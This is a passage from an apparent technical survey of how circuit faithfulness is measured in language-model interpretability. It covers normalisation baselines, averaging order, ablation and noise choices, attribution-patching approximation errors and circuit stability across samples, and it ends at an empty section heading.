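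*A Implies B* (2024), which traces how language models solve small logic puzzles, uses two of these normalisations. It subtracts a baseline run for single attention heads and reports the plain ratio for whole circuits. On the plain ratio, a 13-head circuit in Google's Gemma-2-9B scores 0.94 and the empty circuit scores −1.0. Without the heads that process the stated facts, the circuit scores 0.17. The paper describes the effect that remains after removing any one of the four families of heads as almost trivial. But if the empty circuit counted as zero, 0.17 would become 59%, because it is more than halfway from −1 to 1. The description fits better for the heads that locate the relevant rule and those that make the final decision, since removing either family lowers the score to about −1, or roughly zero on the rescaled measure.

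### Percentages below 0 and above 100

Whether a score is negative also depends on the baseline. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 in the first example would score 13% by the plain ratio, −17% with the ablation baseline and 56% with the corruption baseline. These scores are consistent because the circuit favours the right name slightly, does worse than the fully ablated model, and does far better than the corrupted run.

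On the plain ratio, a negative score normally means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one. With the corruption baseline, it means that the circuit does so by a wider margin than the corrupted run. Patching negative name movers one at a time gives negative scores of this second kind.

A score above 100% means that the circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model, which can happen when the circuit leaves out the negative heads. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use faithfulness both to find components that improve performance and to find every component that affects it. A score of 120% is better than 100% for the first purpose, but is as far from the target as 80% for the second.

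Noising experiments often use a reversed scale, because they start from the clean run and measure damage. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for patching reward models, which score the quality of answers and help train language models. Its standard experiment inserts activations from the run on the rejected answer into the run on the preferred one. The normalised effect is the drop in reward divided by the original difference in reward between the two answers, so 1 means the patch removed the whole preference. This equals one minus the score with the corruption baseline, so 0.9 on one scale is 0.1 on the other.

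A noising patch can also do more damage than the corrupted input itself. In one of Nadaf's tests on the reward model Skywork, patching the first MLP layer lowered the reward by 30.31 units. The average difference between preferred and rejected answers in that category was 6.4 units. If this pair was close to average, the normalised effect would be about 470%, and the preferred answer would score about 24 units below the rejected one. The patch probably damaged something the model needs for both answers. If the effect were reported only as 100%, a reader would conclude that this layer holds the preference.

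### What clipping hides

Clipping turns every score below 0 into 0 and every score above 100% into 100%. This keeps a plot tidy, but it hides components with negative scores and makes a circuit at 160% look like a perfect one.

Clipping each prompt's score to the 0–100% range before averaging also biases the average. A component that scores +20% on half the prompts and −20% on the rest averages 0% without clipping and 10% with it. A circuit that scores 80% on half the prompts and 120% on the rest averages 100% without clipping and 90% with it.

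Niu and colleagues state in their chart-reading study that they don't clip their scores. Mueller and colleagues also leave their summary scores unbounded, because the best and worst values in a realistic network are hard to anticipate and imposing bounds would therefore lose information.

### Averaging before or after dividing

A researcher with many prompts can average the logit differences and then divide, which gives a ratio of means, or divide for each prompt and then average, which gives a mean of ratios. These can be very far apart:

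| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.7 | 2.33 | 383% |

The ratio of means is 2.33 / 2.7, or 86%. The mean of ratios is 383%, although the circuit is within one logit of the full model on every prompt. The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the individual ratios. With $m_i$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ for the circuit's,

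$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \cdot \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

The ratio of means gives the third prompt a weight of 0.1 / 8.1, or 1.2%, whereas the mean of ratios gives it a weight of one third. The ratio of means weights each prompt in proportion to the model's preference, so prompts on which that preference is very weak barely affect the result.

Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by averaging before computing the percentage. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the score was substantially higher. The scores vary widely between prompts, with outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent.

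An ordinary circuit can produce such outliers. GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of IOI sentences. On the other 0.7%, its logit difference is zero or negative, so a large enough sample will contain some values very close to zero. If the full model has a logit difference of 0.01 and the circuit has 3, the ratio is 30,000%. One such prompt in a thousand adds 30 percentage points to the mean of ratios.

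The corruption baseline makes the order of averaging matter less. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4 on all three prompts in the table, the third denominator grows from 0.1 to 4.1, and that prompt scores 122%. The ratio of means becomes 95% and the mean of ratios 99%. The problem returns when corrupting a prompt barely changes the logit difference, because the denominator is then small again.

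The ratio of means is the safer main figure to report, but good performance on prompts with large logit differences can hide failures on other prompts. The median of the individual ratios, 75% in the example, is also useful to report because outliers hardly affect it.

### Rules for small denominators

Dividing prompt by prompt requires a rule for denominators that are negative or near zero. If the full model slightly favours the wrong name, at −0.5, and the circuit favours the right one, at 1, the plain ratio is −200%. A circuit that favours the wrong name twice as strongly as the model does scores +200%. On these prompts, a negative score means that the circuit favours the right name, which is the opposite of its usual meaning.

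Niu and colleagues report that no denominator in their data was smaller than $10^{-6}$. This rules out division by zero, but a denominator of 0.001 would pass the check and could still produce a score of many thousands of percent. Their choice of data probably gives better protection against such scores. They kept only pairs of charts for which both models answered the original and the altered version correctly. A model that answers both correctly should favour a different answer each time, which widens the gap between the two reference scores.

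This rule limits the results to successful cases. When Niu and colleagues changed the scale of a chart's vertical axis, one of their two models answered both versions correctly only 72% of the time, so the rule excluded more than a quarter of these pairs. The filter suits a study of how models succeed, but it couldn't be used to study their errors.

Nadaf's software computes the layer at which half of the final difference in reward has appeared, and returns no value if that difference is about zero. Normalised patching effects are divided by the same difference, but their description includes no such exception. The average differences range from 4.5 to 9.4 units in Skywork, but only from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, the other model tested. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would remove few pairs from Skywork and most of those from ArmoRM, so a sensible cut-off has to depend on each model's scale. Nadaf's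 comparisons avoid the problem by reporting effects in each model's own units, which means their sizes can't be compared between the two models.

Small denominators can also be a sign that the task is unsuitable. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small gets 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions. A circuit that recovers 100% of the model's performance on those questions does the task as poorly as the full model.

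### How recent studies specify their scores

The studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here, together with *A Implies B*, state their reference values clearly. They are less consistent about the remaining choices:

| Work | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Averaging | Values outside 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Everything ablated | Full model | Formula leaves the order open | No bounds |
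| *A Implies B*, heads | Run on the original prompt | Run on the altered prompt | Average, then divide | No clipping in the formula |
| *A Implies B*, circuits | No preference | Full model | Average, then divide | Reports values down to −1.11 |
| Niu and colleagues | Run on the altered chart or prompt | Run on the original | Divide, then average | Explicitly no clipping |
| Nadaf, noising | Unpatched run on the preferred answer | Preference gone | One pair per category | No clipping in the formula |

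In Niu and colleagues' study, a score of 0.9 would mean that a patch restored most of the original preference, whereas for a head in *A Implies B* it would mean that the patch overturned most of that preference. These four works can't show how common each practice is, but they include five different combinations.

Authors could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing the average logit differences of the circuit, the full model, the fully ablated model and the corrupted run. A reader could then calculate all three scores as ratios of means from those four numbers, but would need the values for each prompt to calculate a mean of ratios.

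### Thresholds that move with the sweep

Many sweeps end with a list of important components. Zhang and Nanda avoid picking heads by eye by using a threshold of two standard deviations, but this threshold can exclude a head because another head's effect has grown.

Suppose that in a sweep over 100 heads, heads A and B each have an effect of 0.1 and the others have none. The mean is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so the upper threshold is 0.03 and the rule detects both heads. If B's effect were 0.6 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.13 and the rule would no longer detect A, even though A's effect would still be 0.1.

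The choice of components to sweep has the same influence. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. Sweeping the MLP layers and attention heads together could therefore raise the threshold for every head.

The rule can also detect only a limited number of components. If some heads share the same positive effect and the rest have none, it detects them only when they make up less than a fifth of the sweep. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the rule could detect 28 equally important heads but would detect none if there were 29. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, so the rule could detect all of them only if their effects were close in size. Using swapped names and the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected seven of the 13 heads in the main classes they looked for. The threshold may explain why they missed some of the other six.

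Whether a component passes a fixed cut-off, such as an effect of 0.05, depends on which runs count as 0 and 1, but not on the other components. Mueller and colleagues avoid relying on a single cut-off by scoring each method at many circuit sizes.

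## How the intervention changes the question being asked

Two studies can use the same metric, reference runs and averaging and still report scores that measure different quantities, because they intervened on the model differently. Miller and colleagues, for example, tested a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. The answer is always football, basketball or baseball, and the metric is the share of prompts on which the correct sport has the highest logit of the three. When they replaced every activation in the model with its average over many prompts, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they took the replacement values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the model then had consistent evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit itself also scored 0% with these values, but it scored far higher with averages.

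Both results are correct. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit can output the correct sport when the rest of the model carries no information about the athlete, while resample ablation tests whether it can do so when the rest of the model pushes the output towards another sport.

### Six settings and seven studies

Each of the six settings in Miller and colleagues' specification can produce a gap like this. Two of them, the replacement value and the direction of patching, are familiar by now. The other four are:

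- Granularity is the size of the units into which the experimenter divides the model. They can be whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons.
- The component type is a node, an edge or a branch. Replacing a node changes what every later component receives from it. Replacing an edge changes what one particular later component receives. A branch is a complete path from input to output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so branch tests are often too expensive to run.
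- The token positions can be all of them or only those the circuit specifies.
- The set is either the circuit or its complement, meaning everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues described seven earlier studies in these terms. The three familiar ones are by Wang and colleagues on IOI, Meng and colleagues on factual recall, and Conmy and colleagues, whose search algorithm, ACDC, finds circuits by removing edges one at a time. The others are by Vig and colleagues (2020) on gender bias, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) on Python docstrings, Hanna and colleagues (2023) on choosing a year later than a given one, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) on which sport an athlete plays.

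| Study | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample | All | Denoising | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Resample | Specific | Denoising | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node (path when searching) | Mean | Specific | Noising | Complement |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample | All | Noising | Complement |
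| Docstring | Heads | Node | Resample | All (specific when searching) | Denoising | Circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | All | Noising | Complement |
| Sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | Specific | Noising | Complement |

The methods of the greater-than and sports studies differ only in how they treat token positions, though that setting alone can change a score considerably. Published methods can be hard to classify, even for specialists. In their table, Miller and colleagues list the docstring study as denoising the circuit, but in their appendix they write that it ablated the complement.

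The direction and the set together determine what a good circuit should do:

| | Patch the circuit | Patch the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stays absent |
| Noising | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour survives |

Denoising the circuit and noising the complement both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and papers report both as faithfulness. The denoising test is easier to pass. In the earlier OR circuit, where C is 1 if A or B is 1, a researcher might claim that A alone is the circuit. Denoising A in the corrupted run makes C equal to 1 and restores the behaviour, for a score of 100%. Noising the complement sets B and C to their corrupted values of 0, which breaks the behaviour, for a score of 0%. The scores differ because denoising A lets the clean signal travel through C, which the claimed circuit leaves out, while noising the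 complement blocks that path.

### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Wang and colleagues' 87% comes from one particular combination. They ran the clean prompts and replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. They did this separately for each token position, so a head inside the circuit stayed intact only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues varied these settings on the same circuit:

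- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at all token positions, without distinguishing between them, consistently gave lower scores than using the circuit's specific positions.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Edge ablation at specific positions gave the most awkward result, a median well above 100%. This test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

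The description "mean ablation" is also incomplete without the number of prompts averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts, with the circuit and everything else unchanged.

No fixed factor converts a node score into an edge score. Node ablation keeps every connection between two circuit heads, while edge ablation cuts the connections that aren't part of the claimed circuit. On IOI, cutting them raised the score, so on balance these connections presumably worked against the correct name. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the opposite on a task where the model continues a repeated sequence. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components,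 instead of only the edges ACDC had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Specifying token positions has an equally unpredictable effect on scores. Doing so gave higher scores on IOI but low ones on the docstring circuit, which led Miller and colleagues to conclude that the docstring circuit does significant computation at positions its discoverers hadn't listed.

### A known algorithm with two correct circuits

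In a trained model nobody knows the true circuit, so it's hard to tell whether one of two conflicting scores is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore also used Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position, one of these models, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

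The model has two layers but uses only the MLP of the first and the attention head of the second. The disputed part is the edge directly from the input to that head. The head uses this edge only for the positional encoding, which gives each token's place in the sequence.

The third token has the same positional encoding in every prompt. If the experimenter resamples the edge that carries this encoding to the head, using another prompt, the head receives the same positional information and the output doesn't change. The experimenter concludes that the edge isn't part of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes the positional information and makes the output wrong, which leads to the conclusion that the edge is part of the circuit. Both conclusions are right, and more data wouldn't make them agree, because the two interventions test different things.

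The difference had already affected an evaluation by Conmy and colleagues, who tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and another Tracr model. The algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, but the reference circuits were the ones that zero ablation requires, so none fully recovered them. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of the algorithms with the circuits that resample ablation requires, all three achieved perfect scores.

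### Noise and token replacement

In a denoising experiment, the corrupted run supplies every activation that the patch doesn't replace, so the corruption method is part of the intervention. Zhang and Nanda compared the two common methods, Gaussian noise and token replacement. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching the MLPs at the last token of the subject produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with token replacement, whichever metric was used. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers were patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

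Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, and they looked for signs of this in the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, the name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, give 58% of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the giver's name with the other name keeps this pattern but swaps the two names' roles. Noise breaks the pattern, and the heads give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

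They then restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers attend to. The normalised logit difference rose to 1.04, a full recovery, with token replacement, but only to 0.49 with noise. Both experiments used the same model, metric, normalisation, patching direction and heads. A researcher using replacement would conclude that these heads carry all the relevant information, while one using noise would conclude that they carry about half.

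Noise can give an effect the wrong sign. On clean prompts, head 0.10 helps the model detect the repeated name, but with noise it appeared harmful when measured by either probability or KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's normal attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. They call their evidence tentative and still accept noise where no suitable replacement tokens exist.

Experimenters also choose which tokens to corrupt. Zhang and Nanda's sweeps missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the giver's name, but almost every combination of methods found all three when they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead. Each corruption changes different activations, so it reveals different components.

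### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new run for every patch, so patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast approximation. It needs one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Nanda estimates that activation patching takes about 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching in this example.

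Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one activation $a$, with the rest of the corrupted input held fixed. Then

$$M(a_{\mathrm{clean}}) - M(a_{\mathrm{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\mathrm{clean}} - a_{\mathrm{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\mathrm{corrupted}})$$

The left side is the patching effect. The gradient on the right is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation moves slightly from its corrupted value. Multiplying it by the full distance assumes that this rate stays constant.

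How good this assumption is depends partly on the metric. Take the earlier three-token example, where a patch changed the logits for "Mary", "John" and "the" from 0, 4, 2 to 2, 3, 2, and suppose the logits change in exact proportion to the activation. The only curvature left is then in the metric:

| Metric | Patching effect | Attribution estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.00 | 3.00 |
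| Log probability of "Mary" | 2.59 | 2.84 |
| KL divergence from clean | 2.31 | 2.55 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.196 | 0.045 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is exact for the logit difference, which is linear in the logits. For probability, it misses more than three quarters of the effect because the curve is nearly flat at the start and steepens later. The estimate for accuracy matches the true effect only by coincidence. Accuracy is flat except where the top answer changes, so the estimate would be 0 even for a patch that corrects the answer. The same problem affects KL divergence when the experimenter estimates noising effects from the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero. Every component therefore gets an estimate of zero.

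An attribution score needs its own label because the metric in attribution patching also affects how accurately the formula approximates the intervention. Activation patching runs the same intervention whichever metric the researcher applies afterwards.

In a real model, the layers after the patch also add curvature. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for attention heads but bad for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. Estimates can fail through saturation: if an attention weight is close to zero, a small change to its input barely moves it, so the estimate is close to zero even when the full patch would switch the head on. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, for example by finding the largest estimates and checking them with real patches.

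Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed where the errors come from. With $\delta$ for the change in the activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term is the curvature along the direction of the patch, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that is usually smaller. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's and almost uncorrelated with it.

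They measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task, taking the five components with the largest true effects each time. As a share of the range of true effects, the average error was:

| Task | Combinations | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15% | 22% |
| Greater-than | 4 | 7% | 44% |
| Factual recall | 5 | 42% | 69% |

The tasks aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and Wang swapped names for IOI and inserted a random token for the other two. They also used log probability as their metric, which adds curvature that the logit difference wouldn't.

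Attribution patching errors can change which heads enter a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 helps detect the repeated name in IOI. It ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept the 20 heads with the largest attribution patching estimates would leave out head 4.11.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by computing the curvature term, which takes an additional backward pass. For IOI in GPT-2, this lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the correction into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. But in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the IOI error from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large for the approximation. They also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89%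 of the components whose error exceeded 50%, although only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used the logit difference and still found large errors. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and components tended to be wrong in the same direction from one prompt to the next. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove such consistent errors, but their consistency makes them predictable. By measuring some effects exactly on separate prompts, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%.

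The approximation can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest positive estimate was for changes to directions in the instruction, but real patching gave a negative effect for these changes.

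The label "gradient-based" is too vague; a usable one has to name the estimator, the metric and the run that supplied the gradient. Relevance patching, one of the methods described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), multiplies the same difference in activations by a gradient from a modified backward pass. Nanda's formula uses the gradient from the corrupted run, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the gradient from the clean run.

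### Testing whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. On IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that mechanism's contribution, so it suits researchers who only want to know how the model chooses between the names.

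X-Proportion supports this claim about as strongly as an example can, since the algorithm is known and both circuits are correct. But it is a compiled toy model in which one edge supplies only positional information, and edges in trained models are unlikely to carry just one kind of information.

The results in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) are harder to explain as a change of task. The study trains language models further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, and it tests every circuit with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Mean ablation should be the easier test, as it was for the sports circuit, because it removes information without adding evidence for a wrong answer. A more likely explanation is that an average of many activations can be a vector the model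 never produces, and that the damage accumulates when thousands of edges carry such vectors. This fits the study's observation that circuits became more sensitive as it ablated more edges.

Some results hardly depend on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads to find the backup heads in the IOI circuit. It scores each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with noise and 0.75 with means. The paper's own method, which ranks heads by their effect when other heads are ablated too, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. Backup heads do little until other heads are ablated, so the single-head test was poorly suited to finding them whatever replacement values it used. This is one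 method's check on one task, but it shows that results can depend on the replacement value because the experiment measures the wrong effect.

Miller and colleagues' claim therefore holds for some of the disagreements but not others. It holds when someone can state the different question each method answers. In X-Proportion, for example, the circuit has to supply the positions itself under zero ablation but is given them under resample ablation. Averages over seven prompts and over a hundred, however, address the same question, and the larger average is a better estimate. Gaussian noise mostly belongs with this second case, since few researchers want to know how a model behaves when its attention patterns have broken down.

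### What can be recomputed and what has to be run again

Researchers can change four of the six choices behind a published score after the experiment if they have saved the model's outputs. Zhang and Nanda's sweep over 144 heads and 500 prompts consists of 72,000 patched runs, and storing all 50,257 final logits for each run at 32-bit precision would take about 14.5 gigabytes. With those files and the clean and corrupted logits, anyone could switch from probability to logit difference, choose a different zero point, average in a different order or move the detection threshold without running the model again.

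Changing the prompts or the intervention requires running the model again. The logits from a resample ablation can't be used to determine what the model would have done under mean ablation, so changing the replacement value requires another 72,000 runs. These runs take little compute on GPT-2 small, and Miller and colleagues' software library supports zero, mean and resample ablation. On a large model, the second sweep takes as much compute as the first.

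Saved outputs are less useful for two common methods, attribution patching and automated circuit discovery. Attribution patching requires a new backward pass for each new metric, because the gradient depends on the metric. In automated circuit discovery, the algorithm also uses the metric to guide its search. A researcher can use saved outputs to score the finished circuit with another metric, but not to determine which circuit the algorithm would have found with that metric.

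Agreeing on metrics would therefore make existing results comparable only where the interventions already match. A benchmark can fix the counterfactual prompts for everyone, but individual papers need other solutions. *Circuit Condensation* uses one type of ablation for all its size comparisons and doesn't claim that its circuits work under the others. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) goes further. It fixes its sets of attention heads, then measures their effects under removal and under patching in both directions. This multiplies the number of runs but shows how far each reported effect depends on the intervention.

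## How much a score changes when the experiment is repeated

Suppose two papers test circuits for the same task with the same metric, normalisation and intervention, and report scores of 87% and 80%. The scores can be compared directly, but the gap between them might disappear if both teams repeated their experiments.

Scores vary between prompts, between samples of prompts, between models, and with the settings of the method that finds the circuit. Using more prompts reduces only the variation between samples. A difference between two scores can therefore be much larger than the sampling noise and still disappear when someone changes a setting.

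### Spread between prompts

In Miller and colleagues' tests, the interquartile range of scores for individual prompts (the width of the middle half) reached 50 percentage points. With that spread, a circuit that averages 87% might score below 62% on a quarter of the prompts and above 112% on another quarter.

This spread isn't the same as the uncertainty of the average. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ the number of independent prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the average is

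$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For normally distributed scores, an interquartile range of 50 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 37. If each of the two papers used its own sample of 100 prompts, the difference between their averages would have a margin of about ±10 points, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts each, the margin would be about ±3 points, clearly smaller than the gap, but the circuits would still do badly on many prompts.

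Real scores also include the extreme ratios described earlier. A single prompt with a score of 30,000% in a sample of 1,000 would widen the interval for one average to about ±59 points.

The bootstrap is a more flexible way to get an interval, since it also works for medians and ratios of means. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing prompts, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher repeats this many times and recomputes the score each time. The spread of these scores shows how much the score depends on which prompts were in the sample.

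Running both circuits on the same prompts can make the comparison much more precise. Hard prompts tend to lower both scores, so the difference on each prompt usually varies less than the scores do. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 prompts give a margin of error of ±2 points instead of ±10. This calculation requires the scores for each prompt, so readers can't do it from two published averages.

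### Looking at the results early

These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If the researcher instead checks the score after every batch and stops once the result looks clear, false positives become more likely. With five equally spaced checks, the false positive rate rises from a nominal 5% to about 14%.

Confidence sequences solve this problem with intervals that are wide enough to hold at every sample size simultaneously. A simple version applies to scores that always lie between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded values, gives these margins for a 95% interval:

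| When the interval is valid | Margin | With 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At one sample size fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)\,/\,2n}$ | ±6 points |
| At every sample size | $\sqrt{\ln(2n(n+1)/0.05)\,/\,2n}$ | ±13 points |

The wider interval lets the researcher stop at any time. More refined methods give narrower intervals. Neither formula works for an unbounded normalised score, because a single extreme prompt could move the average by any amount.

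A confidence sequence also doesn't help a researcher who tries 20 circuits on the same prompts and reports the best. The highest of 20 noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate, so the chosen circuit needs a final test on new prompts.

### Why small fluctuations produce different circuits

Scoring a fixed circuit is the simpler case. Many studies also use the prompts to find the circuit, so a new sample of prompts can change the circuit too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the circuit changes.

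They began with single edges in GPT-2 small, where computing exact patching effects was practical. For each edge, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the edge's effect across prompts divided by the size of its average effect. It was often about 0.5 with exact patching. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient approximation to edges, it often exceeded 1, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already differ between prompts.

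Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and 100 independent prompts, the standard error of an edge's average effect is 5% of the effect. However, finding a circuit requires a yes or no decision about each edge, and an error of 5% can change that decision for edges near the cut-off.

Suppose a method keeps the three edges with the largest average effects out of five:

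| Edge | First sample | In the circuit | Second sample | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.31 | Yes | 0.29 | No |
| 3 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.28 | No |
| 4 | 0.29 | No | 0.31 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.28 | No | 0.30 | Yes |

No effect changed by more than 0.02, but the two circuits have only one edge in common. Méloux and colleagues measure this agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

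$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. In the example it is 1/5, or 0.2. Two circuits of 20 edges each have an index of 0.67 if they share 16 edges and 0.33 if they share 10.

For the main experiment, they ran a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They drew 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of model and task, ran the entire search on each sample, and compared the circuits in pairs. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb.

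| Task | Measure | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| | Circuit error | 11% | 66% | 69% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Jaccard index | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | Circuit error | 8% | 80% | 75% |
| Greater-than | Jaccard index | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| | Circuit error | – | 21% | 21% |

The perfect index of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because the circuit found there with the standard settings has only one edge. No other combination reaches 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

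A method can return much the same inadequate circuit each time. On subject-verb agreement, for example, the Llama circuits overlap fairly well, but their outputs disagree with the full model's on at least three quarters of the prompts. On IOI, the Llama circuits are both unstable and inadequate, and the instability could disappear with a method that found better circuits.

Circuits were less stable across bootstrap samples (average Jaccard index 0.56) than across new datasets from the same generator (0.79) or paraphrased prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the conditions probably differed in other ways too. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error was 66% with bootstrap samples and 15% with new datasets, a much larger difference than resampling should cause.

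### Changing the settings of the search

Méloux and colleagues then fixed the data and varied the gradient method, the replacement values and the way of combining prompts. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one configuration found 28 edges and another found 10. The reported Jaccard index of 0.086 means they shared only three edges. Their circuit errors were 19% and 20%.

On IOI in the same model, five of the seven configurations gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 69% and the same KL divergence to two digits. Such different circuits may score alike because none of them performs much of the task. Their lack of overlap would then be weak evidence about how the model performs it.

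Varying several settings together on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The most common edge, from the eleventh of the twelve MLP layers to the output, appeared in 92%. The circuits were much more alike in the edges they excluded than in the edges they included. Researchers could report how often each edge appears, which a single circuit doesn't show.

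Low overlap may come from a small sample or a poor approximation, in which case more prompts or exact patching will reduce it. It may also arise because several different circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well, in which case it will remain even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues draw this distinction, but their measurements can't separate the two explanations.

### Different edges, one mechanism

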